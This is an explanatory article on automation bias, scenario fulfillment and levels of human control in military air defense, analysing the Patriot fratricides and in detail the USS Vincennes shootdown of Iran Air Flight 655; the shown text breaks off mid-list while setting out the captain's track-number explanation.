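# Automation bias and scenario fulfillment in military human–machine incidents

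## Automated weapons, warning systems and the people who supervise them

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Scenario fulfillment is perceiving incoming data as fitting an event one already expects, even when the data contradict it. Both terms recur in studies of military accidents in which people supervised a weapon or warning system that did much of its work automatically. Most of these systems are air defenses, which detect aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down. Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 such systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and put the number of states that operate them at 89 or more.

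Four incidents come up repeatedly. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet missile-warning satellite system Oko, described in Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, after the ship had tracked the aircraft without firing. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew in what soldiers call fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces.

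The people in all four cases were exercising supervisory control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan introduced the term for arrangements where a machine does the task and a person monitors it, sets its limits and steps in when needed. For example, a night guard exercises supervisory control when they use cameras to watch a warehouse instead of patrolling it, choose which doors trigger an alarm, and walk over when an alarm goes off.

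### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an unknown aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield and heads for an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and missile launchers.

Detection is almost entirely automated. The radar sends out pulses and receives the echoes, and a computer combines successive echoes from one object into a radar track, which appears on a screen as a numbered symbol with a position, course, speed and altitude. Aegis also has a setting, which the crew can switch on or off, that deletes any track matching preset criteria for a false one, such as an echo from bad weather. The person's job at this stage is to notice the new symbol, and the radar can reportedly follow more than a hundred objects at once.

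The computer updates the track's figures as the aircraft flies. An operator selects the symbol and reads the figures from a small display at their own console. In 1988 crews had to get the altitude that way because the large shared screens could not show it in real time, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

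The combat information center is the room on a warship where screens display sensor data and officers prepare engagement decisions. One sailor identifies contacts, another reports track data to the room over a voice circuit, and a coordinator runs the air battle. The captain sits with the senior officers in front of the large screens. The captain may therefore hear a contact's altitude over the circuit without ever reading it on a display. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unavoidable. He wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle.

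A Patriot crew works in a van called the engagement control station. The Army's manual for the system, *FM-44-15-1*, describes the firing battery as Patriot's basic operational element, with six batteries in a normal battalion. Each battery has one control station, a radar, a power plant and a group of launchers.

Automated systems help least with identification. The system sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code in one of several modes. Modes I, II and IV are military. Airliners answer in Mode III, but any military aircraft can too, and US Department of Defense investigators noted that Iranian military aircraft had used Modes I, II and III and had at times flown along airline routes. A missing reply is also weak evidence, because the transponder may be broken or switched off. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn,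 Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 US Navy training manual that warned crews about faulty IFF equipment but still told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it had not answered correctly.

If the crew has switched on the automatic identification rules, the computer combines the IFF answer with the track's location, speed and course and labels the aircraft friend, unknown or hostile. Otherwise a person chooses the label, using much the same clues. The person may also have evidence the computer lacks, such as an airline timetable, an intelligence warning or a pilot's failure to answer a radio challenge. Crowe wrote that determining the type of aircraft, which Aegis could not do, was "still a matter for human judgment."

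To recommend a target, the computer next compares the track with stored criteria and marks it as a threat. If there are several threats, it ranks them. Bode and Watts attribute the ranking entirely to the machine, though people wrote the criteria beforehand. The crew checks the proposed target against the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a unit may use force, and looks for anything that contradicts the threat label.

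On the cruiser, the captain decides whether to fire. In the Patriot van, the tactical control officer authorizes the launch and an enlisted soldier fires the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), a description of that soldier's job. Both systems also have an automatic setting in which the machine launches at any target that meets set conditions unless a person stops it. That person may have very little time to act. Bode and Watts give about six seconds from detection to engagement for several short-range systems in automatic operation.

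A missile-warning system such as Oko performs the early steps of this sequence but not the last. Its sensors detect what may be a launch, and its computers raise an alarm. A duty officer then decides whether to report the alarm to commanders as a real attack.

### Terms for what goes wrong

The examples for the remaining terms share one invented setting. A coastguard officer watches a harbor at night through a window and on a radar screen, with software that flags boats likely to be smuggling.

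The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) define it in the now-standard wording as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing." A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A coastguard officer, for example, takes this shortcut by reading the list of boats the system has flagged and no longer looking at the radar or out of the window.

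Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer does nothing about an unlit boat that is plainly visible on the radar screen because the software hasn't flagged it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence that contradicts it. For example, the software flags the midnight ferry, and the officer sends a patrol boat to board it even though the ferry is listed on the timetable on the wall.

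Writers differ on how broadly they define the second category. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita count any case in which a person follows incorrect directions from the automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, includes both people who saw the contrary evidence and overrode it and people who never checked. A warning to "look at the other instruments" would help only the people who never checked.

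Skitka's report also shows how common both errors can be. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, watching gauges and a map while steering. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had only the gauges missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The group with the aid still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses compared with about 84 for the other group. Students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at roughly 81 percent when the true figure was 94, so a person's stated opinion of a machine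 is a poor guide to how much they will depend on it.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works. For example, after a quiet season, a coastguard officer who also answers the telephone might check the radar every twenty minutes instead of every two. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Complacency affects how often people check the machine, whereas automation bias leads them to substitute its output for their own judgment when they make a decision. Either can cause an error of omission.

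Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, an officer might ignore every flag from smuggling-detection software because it once flagged the harbormaster's yacht, even though the software has caught more smugglers over the season than the officer has. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that someone strongly biased toward a machine cannot also be averse to it, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse, so aversion and automation bias are not two ends of one scale.

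A person supervising a machine may have calibrated trust, meaning they rely on it only as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. For example, an officer who has learned that the software does well on clear nights and badly in rain follows it in clear weather but goes to the window to check when it rains.

In scenario fulfillment, people misread information to fit what they expect, even when their equipment is working correctly. For example, an officer might hear that smugglers will come at midnight in a fast grey boat. When a grey boat appears at midnight, the screen shows it slowing from ten knots to six, but the officer reports over the radio that it is speeding up. Navy medical staff tentatively suggested scenario fulfillment to the Vincennes investigation as an explanation for reports that did not match the ship's data.

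### Believing a wrong machine, misreading a right one

The ferry and grey boat cases both ended with a patrol boat sent after innocent people, but blind faith in technology explains only the ferry case, where the officer believed software that was wrong. The officer in the grey boat case would have avoided the mistake by believing the display, which was correct.

Crews who believe wrong outputs need independent evidence, time to look at it and some readiness to doubt the machine. Teaching distrust could make things worse for crews who misread correct outputs, who instead need displays that are harder to misread and someone else in the room who checks the figures independently.

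The Patriot shootdowns belong mainly with the first failure, since the system classified friendly aircraft as missiles and, in at least some of the incidents, a person confirmed the engagement. The Vincennes is harder to place, and the literature has confused the facts. The US Department of Defense record does not show Aegis identifying the airliner as civilian, because the system was not built to do so. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis made this identification, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeat the claim, using the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do when a crew rejects a correct identification. Aegis did have correct data, including an altitude that rose throughout the flight while the captain heard that it was falling. Bode and Watts note that some writers call the case "under-trust," which they define as ignoring relevant information from a system or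 overriding it without justification. Bode and Watts themselves blame the complexity of the whole human–machine system.

Misperception seems a better description than aversion to the machine's answer. Aversion requires a person to take in the answer and then reject it, and there is no evidence in the record that anyone on the Vincennes considered a rising altitude and decided that the radar was wrong. The officer who advised the captain did trust too readily, but he trusted a colleague's spoken report rather than the machine.

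### Kinds of evidence

Distinguishing automation bias from scenario fulfillment requires knowing what was on the screen and what the operator believed was on it. Official investigations sometimes have evidence of both. They examine real crews in real danger, but each covers a single event whose outcome everyone already knows, and witnesses may misremember it. In 1988 the investigators had second-by-second radar data and a record of the buttons many operators had pressed. The witnesses' accounts differed so much from these records that the investigators sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist.

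Experiments can isolate a machine's effect by presenting the same event with and without the machine, but nobody dies if a participant makes a mistake. Skitka's students took part for course credit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 West Point cadets on a target-identification task in an online survey that took a median of twelve minutes.

Researchers who study crews in simulators or on exercises can observe a mistake as it passes from one person to the next, but these studies usually involve few teams, all of whom know that the attack is not real. Researchers can also use mathematical or conceptual models to work out how speed, error rates and the rules for approving a shot interact, even for weapons that no one has yet used in war. The results are only as good as the models' assumptions about how people behave.

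Press and official reports are often the only source on weapons now in use, and they come from people who want to protect secrets or promote a position. For example, when Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue from open sources, they found the development history and main components of the A-135, Russia's anti-ballistic missile system, but almost nothing about which decisions are automated.

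## Approving each shot or vetoing the machine: models of engagement control

Under management by consent, a machine carries out an action it has proposed only if a person approves. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. A cruiser captain who orders each launch is working by consent, so no missile leaves the ship if the captain does nothing. If the captain switches Aegis to its automatic setting, the ship is working by exception, and doing nothing allows the missile to launch.

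### Ten levels and four stages

Both arrangements have a place on a scale that engineers first drew up for underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and graded the ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. Sheridan later reworded the scale, and Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, adapted it for US Army air defense. It has ten levels:

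| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once approved | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a delay | Can veto during the delay |
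| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it is programmed to judge that necessary | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Does everything | Has no say |

Management by consent is level 5 and management by exception is level 6.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automated work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, because a single number cannot describe a weapon that does some jobs alone and leaves others to its crew. In an air defense engagement, radar detection is acquisition and identification is analysis. Ranking threats and recommending a target are part of choosing an action, and the launch carries it out.

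A Patriot crew that switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode moves the launch from level 5 automation, in which a person has to approve it, to level 6. Hawley and colleagues call the switch "trading control," because the crew hands a job to the computer and can later take it back. The computer classifies tracks in both modes, so a crew that insists on approving every launch may still approve one at an aircraft that the computer has mislabeled.

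Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defense against missiles. In automatic mode it works by exception, finding, tracking and firing at targets by itself unless the crew orders it to hold fire. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, describe a Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, whose manufacturer advertises that it handles everything from surveillance to destruction and then selects the next target. They warn that public information on such features is vague and at times contradictory, and that they do not know the rules of engagement under which crews use these weapons. Any level of human control assigned to a weapon in service is therefore partly a guess.

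Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, object that the scale lists the possible divisions of work without explaining how a supervisor should decide when to move from one to another. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. Levels 5 and 6 are useful names for two sets of rules, but they do not measure how well a tired officer will apply either set.

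### How many approvals a person can give

Consent takes time, and a simple formula from queueing theory gives the share of a person's time that it takes:

load = arrivals per hour × review time in hours

If software sends an officer 20 tracks an hour and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them takes 40 minutes of every hour, a load of 0.67. At 40 tracks an hour, reviewing them would take 80 minutes, a load of 1.33. The officer can clear only 30 of the 40, so the backlog grows by ten tracks every hour for as long as they keep arriving at that rate.

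Waits can be long even when the load is below 1, because tracks arrive in clumps. In the standard textbook case, where arrivals are random and most reviews are short but a few are long, the average wait before a review begins is the average review time multiplied by load/(1 − load). For the officer with 20 tracks an hour, the average wait is four minutes, during which an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 30 nautical miles. At 27 tracks an hour, the load is 0.9 and the average wait is 18 minutes. A crew with spare time on average may therefore still be too slow.

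The formula treats review time as fixed, but people can hurry. An officer can keep up with 40 tracks an hour by spending 90 seconds on each, or with 120 by spending 30. No queue forms, but the checks become less thorough. A planner should therefore calculate the load from the time a proper check needs. At the officers' current pace, the load may look manageable only because they have stopped checking.

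Reviewing only the exceptions lowers the officer's load. If ten of the 40 tracks look odd and the officer examines only those, the load falls to 0.33. The machine handles the other 30 without review, which is worthwhile only if the mistakes are among the ten.

The two modes also fail differently when there is too much to review. Under consent, the ten tracks an hour that the officer never reaches go unengaged, so missiles may get through, whereas under exception the machine fires at those tracks without review and may hit airliners.

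### A veto that comes too late

A veto works only if the officer can use it before the machine fires. Suppose an officer needs two seconds to notice that a target has been announced, eight to check it, one to decide and one to press the button, or twelve in all. A 30-second delay before firing leaves enough time for a veto, but with a six-second delay the missile launches while the officer is still checking the target. With the shorter delay, a system that the manual describes as level 6 is level 7 in practice, because the crew learns of the shot after it has been fired.

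The officer could act within the six-second limit by pressing the veto button without checking anything. But that would stop correct shots as well as wrong ones, and the ship would lose the protection the system is meant to provide.

Goalkeeper and Crotale Next Generation, a French short-range missile system, are among the weapons that respond in about six seconds. Any human intervention has to happen within that time, which also includes the machine's own work. Watts and Bode describe the Crotale operator's role as a time-restricted veto, but the passage they quote in support is about overriding the computer's choice of sensor, a smaller power than stopping a shot.

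Crews of such weapons have more influence before an engagement than during one. For instance, they can leave the gun out of automatic mode while their own helicopters are flying nearby, or switch it on only when they expect missiles. These decisions can take minutes and apply to every target that later appears, but they do not help with an airliner that appears once the system is on.

### What the experiments tested

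Much of the experimental evidence on consent comes from airline pilots. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots should have caught before letting the cockpit automation proceed.

Some of the conflicts lay in the instruction itself. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other cases the instruction was sound, but the automation did either more or less than the pilot expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a US Air Force paper, describes a real example in which some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions already stored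 for an approach when the pilot enters a new landing runway, even if it is parallel to the old one.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the automation carried out an instruction badly, and they were most likely to miss the problem when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a pilot who enters a new runway into the system will check that the runway has changed, but has no particular reason to check for other changes. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

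Making approval easier did not help pilots in a 1999 simulator study that Olson reports. Some of them had a system that loaded air traffic control instructions straight into the flight computer, so they did not have to type in the altitude by hand, which is tedious but makes a pilot look at the number. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an impossible descent. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, their response was late or misdirected, and some looked for a fault in the autopilot.

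Distrust of the machine did not protect pilots either. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The finding about air traffic control is easier to explain, since a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to examine the instruction. These publications seem to draw on the same line of simulator work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also describe pilots working by consent, with no group working by exception, so they show that people approve things they should refuse, but not that a veto would have worked better.

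Dekker and Woods studied only management by exception. They gathered four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display and gave them the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. In the scenario, one aircraft lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, near a stream of rush-hour traffic.

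One controller wanted to take charge of every incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. They considered having all pilots announce their maneuvers, but that would have flooded the controllers with messages. They then considered taking control of only the nearest aircraft, but that might have pushed those into the traffic behind. In the end they doubted that they needed to intervene at all. Dekker and Woods conclude that supervising by exception puts people in a double bind. Early on, they have too little evidence to justify intervening, and by the time they have enough, little time is left to act.

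The group had no hard time limit, so slow reactions cannot explain the result. The exercise was small, and without a comparison group it cannot show that controllers would have done better by approving each maneuver. It does show that a longer veto window would not fully solve the problem, because a supervisor also has to know what would justify a veto.

In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents preferred management by consent, most often citing control as their reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was not critical. Air defense often combines high time pressure and workload with a highly critical task, so the survey gives no clear guidance there. It also measured pilots' preferences, and they may not perform best with the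 approach they prefer.

### Whether consent is always safer

Requiring consent means the system holds fire by default, so nobody gets shot by mistake if the officer is distracted, confused or absent. That makes consent the better choice when waiting carries little risk, as with a lone unidentified aircraft that is still far away. But if the track is a missile, the default protects only the people who might be fired on, and waiting can kill the crew.

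Heavy load weakens the case further, because approval can become a habit. An officer who has approved 50 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the fifty-first to be wrong, and has reason to hurry when others are waiting. Defenders of consent can answer that this is a fault of staffing and displays. At 40 tracks an hour, a second officer would cut the load from 1.33 to 0.67 each, and a display that showed why the computer had chosen a target might catch some of the errors that the 757 pilots missed. This answer seems right, but it doesn't help when one check takes longer than the missile's remaining flight, since two officers working on separate tracks don't finish each check any faster than one would.

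Supporters of management by exception argue that it frees people for the unusual case. Olson cites some evidence for this from studies of instrument landings, in which automation improved pilots' detection of failures when it reduced their workload without hiding what the system was doing. But people with little to do stop watching. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated operators struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log is a common remedy, but they can write down readings without thinking about them. Hawley and colleagues also cite experiments in which more reliable automation did more harm when it finally failed. A veto is therefore likely to be weakest when the crew has had no recent reason to use it.

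A crew can match the mode to the target, using automatic fire for ballistic missiles, which leave no time for discussion, and requiring approval for aircraft. Patriot units engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, and Hawley and colleagues count the interceptions as a success. But this approach depends on identifying the target correctly. If the computer labels a friendly jet as a missile, as happened in 2003, a crew following this rule will handle the jet in automatic mode, which gives them the least time to notice the error.

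## What the USS Vincennes investigation found about expectation and misread data

The misidentification on the Vincennes came from a sailor, not from a computer as in the Patriot shootdowns. The sailor announced that an aircraft climbing away from the Iranian airport of Bandar Abbas was an F-14 fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and the crew still believed it was an F-14 when their missiles hit it seven minutes after takeoff.

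Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense investigation. Aegis recorded its data on magnetic tapes, but analysts could not recover the button presses from the consoles of the captain, Will Rogers, and two of his senior officers. As a result, nobody knows what those three men called up on their displays.

### Recorded and reported data

The table compares the tapes with what the crew reported at the time or recalled afterwards. Times are Iranian local time. The only IFF reply that Aegis recorded from the aircraft was Mode III, code 6760.

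| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Takeoff | – | An F-4 or F-14 taking off; Mode III, code 6675 |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | No airliner due, according to the schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | 9,800 feet |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Mode II, code 1100; possible F-14 |
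| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | 8,000 to 9,000 feet; descending (one operator), slowly rising (one officer) |
| 10:22 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 to 10,000 | 360 | 9,000 to 12,000 feet; descending (at least two operators) |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 to 12,000 | 371 to 382 | 11,000, 7,800 or 7,700 feet; 450 knots |
| 10:24 | 12 to 8 | 12,370 to 13,500 | 380 to 385 | 6,000 to 10,000 feet and descending; 445 knots |

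Most of the last column comes from memory, and some of the memories are probably of a later moment. One man remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. Fogarty's team matched this to a real reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Several others remembered 7,800 feet, or close to it, from before the launch. One of them said of the number, "I haven't been able to get [it] out of my mind." They too may have been remembering the later reading.

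The radio warnings are better evidence of what the crew was reading, because they were broadcast at the time and other ships heard some of them. The Vincennes correctly broadcast the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Some of these warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter," so the crew was reporting a steady climb while believing the aircraft was coming to attack.

The investigators concluded that Rogers, too, heard correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, the sailor who read track data over the command circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

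### How the crew came to expect an F-14

Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. American ships in the Gulf challenged no F-14s by radio in the first half of June, but seven between then and 2 July. Commanders had told crews to expect Iranian retaliation for recent Iraqi successes, and intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The Vincennes crew also knew about the earlier attack on the USS Stark.

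On 18 April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas while American and Iranian ships were fighting. On 3 July the Vincennes was in a similar battle. It had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before Flight 655 took off. One of its two main guns then jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment onto the floor of the combat information center. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was well placed to guide an attacker.

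Several men remembered hearing "F-4" or "F-14" as soon as the aircraft took off. The apparent confirmation came about three minutes later, when the identification supervisor's small, separate readout for IFF replies showed Mode II, code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The readout picked up replies from one area at a time, and the supervisor had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft he had selected. He left it over the airport at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface of the sea, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked there.

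The supervisor announced a possible F-14. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but another crew member labeled its symbol "F-14" on the large screen.

The supervisor had also checked the airline schedule but missed Flight 655, which was on it. The flight took off 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history of the incident, attributes the oversight to the delay, the dark room and a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

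After that, the crew read one ambiguous sign after another as evidence of an attack:

- The pilot did not answer the warnings. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian frequency, and an airline pilot who did hear a warning to an "Iranian F-14" would have had no reason to reply.
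- The aircraft was three or four miles from the middle of its airway. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the ship's screen drew it as a single line, and Rogers had seen airliners keep to the center.
- The ship detected no radar signals from an F-14. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles partly for this reason, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off.
- The ship pointed its missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which would set off a warning in most fighters but not in an airliner. One officer thought the aircraft then veered toward the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. Its recorded course had varied by only about four degrees in the last four minutes.

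One officer challenged the label. He saw the aircraft slowly gaining altitude, jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

A silent F-14 hiding near an airway with its radar off would have produced almost all the same signs as an airliner. The aircraft's climb was the best evidence that it was not attacking, so misreading its altitude was the most serious mistake the crew could make.

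The crew of the frigate USS Sides heard the Vincennes identify the aircraft as an F-14 and still read its altitude as rising. Two of them recalled deciding it was a regular airline flight. Cox writes that their captain, David Carlson, also judged it to be an airliner. In the 1988 record, Carlson called the aircraft no threat, but most of his reasons would also have applied to an F-14, such as that type's limited ability to attack ships. The Sides crew had an easier task because their ship was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying toward it.

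### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Aegis provided flight data on the aircraft but did not identify it as civilian. Writers who say it did are confusing that data with a label. The radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. An operator first labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy," and crew members later changed the label to F-14.

The altitude, speed, position and IFF code that Aegis displayed fitted an airliner well, but none of them ruled out a fighter. The plane was flying at about 360 knots when it was 20 miles from the ship, for example, and an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots.

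Early press accounts added to the confusion about whether the airliner had sent a military signal. The tapes contained no such signal from the airliner, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. But Pentagon officials were still saying in August 1988 that the airliner had sent both civilian and military signals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*.

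The main Aegis display showed no Mode II reply for this track, while the supervisor's separate readout showed a genuine reply that probably came from a different aircraft. Because the two conflicted, it is too simple to say that the machine was right and the people were wrong. Deferring to the equipment would not have told the crew which to believe, since they also needed to know that only the main display tied each reply to a particular track. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the readout follow the selected aircraft automatically.

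### Scenario fulfillment

The Navy psychiatrist and the physiologist whom Fogarty called in introduced the term "scenario fulfillment" to the case. They reached Bahrain only after the formal hearing had closed. They wrote of "the concept of" scenario fulfillment, which suggests that they were borrowing an existing idea, and said only that it could seem to apply. They wrote that "the mind may reject incongruent data" and misperceive things in ways that keep its picture consistent.

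Fogarty drew heavily on their advice in his opinions, which are separate from his findings of fact. He wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role." He thought the tactical information coordinator appeared to have distorted the data in an unconscious attempt to fit a preconceived scenario. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, wrote more firmly that the coordinator could not have been reading from his own display, which would have shown the opposite of what he was reporting.

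On 6 October 1988, five psychologists representing the American Psychological Association testified before a panel of the House Armed Services Committee. Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan told Congress that the captain and crew had suffered from "expectancy bias," according to *The psychology of USS Vincennes incident* (2014). They believed the aircraft was hostile, so they failed to see it climbing and imagined a fighter diving at them. The witnesses also blamed the equipment and the conditions, warning that a flood of technical information, poor communication among crew members and outside stress can together cause serious errors of judgment, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). They added that complicated technology often isolates the people who most need to talk to one another.

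Scenario fulfillment combines two effects that psychologists usually separate. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to give that evidence more weight than evidence against it. Rogers's air-defense adviser may have shown this bias when he passed on the reports of descent without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

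Expectations affect perception. For example, a proofreader who knows what a sentence should say can look straight at the spot where a word is missing and not notice. A sailor who sincerely reported a descent while looking at a display that read 12,000 feet and rising would have made the same kind of error. Unlike the adviser, whom better evidence would have helped only if he had looked at it, this sailor would have looked at the evidence and misread it.

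### Klein's defense of the captain

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced people, such as fire commanders, make decisions under pressure. He found that they seldom compare options. Instead, they use experience to categorize a situation quickly, and the category suggests what to do (Klein, 2008).

In the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein describes in *Sources of Power*, a commander recognizes a situation as typical from a pattern of cues. The commander then expects a likely course of events and thinks of the usual response. They imagine carrying it out and go ahead if it seems to work. If not, they adjust it or consider the next one. Expectations are useful because an expert who sees something that does not fit them will look again.

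Klein describes how people who have built an explanation can explain away each piece of contrary evidence and lose track of how much they have dismissed. The crew's treatment of the missing radar signals seems to be an example. An attacker could reasonably have switched its radar off, but this was one more assumption the crew needed to keep believing the aircraft was an F-14.

*"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007), a reader's account of Klein's argument, explains that Klein nevertheless defends Rogers. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. If Rogers had held his fire and an F-14 had then hit the ship, critics could have called that expectancy bias too, saying that he had ignored the odds. Klein concludes that expectancy bias "explains too much."

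The figures support the decision to fire less strongly than they appear to. Ships challenge aircraft that already seem suspicious, so the 150 challenged were not a fair sample of air traffic in a region where more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through a single control center in one week. An Iranian military aircraft was also not necessarily an attacker. The US Department of Defense investigators dated the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping to 2 February, so none of the 125 military aircraft challenged in June had made a confirmed attack after being challenged. Rogers could fairly reply that none of those aircraft had approached a ship during a gun battle.

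Klein's objection is stronger against the claim that expectancy explains the decision to fire than against the claim that it explains the altitude error. The decision could be defended or condemned, but the tapes show that the altitude reports were wrong, and that they erred in the direction that someone expecting an attack would.

Klein puts more of the blame on the display. The console readout did not show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them. Admiral Crowe made much the same point in 1988, suggesting that the Navy examine a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The lack of a trend indicator explains how a busy crew could have missed the climb, but not why anyone would report 7,800 feet when the screen read 12,000.

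### Two rival mechanisms

Fogarty's team thought it "entirely possible" that someone had confused distance with altitude. If the coordinator read out only the distance as the aircraft approached, a listener might have taken "eleven, ten, nine" for thousands of feet. The coordinator might also have misread the two numbers on his own display. According to Crist, he reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, exactly the rate this confusion would produce. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. The investigators had no direct evidence of the mix-up, but it would explain the reported descent without assuming that anyone had mentally rejected the data on the screen.

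Rogers offered a different explanation, which Dotterway set out in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. It depends on the numbers that ships use to refer to radar tracks when they share data:

1. The Vincennes and the Sides detected the airliner at almost the same time. The Vincennes numbered it 4474, and the Sides eventually numbered it 4131.
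2. Aegis recognized that the two tracks were the same aircraft and kept 4131. It did this automatically and did not alert the operators. The number 4474 became free.
3. The destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending and speeding up. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then joined the data link and brought the A-6's track with it.
4. With the airliner 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and got the A-6's data. The answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

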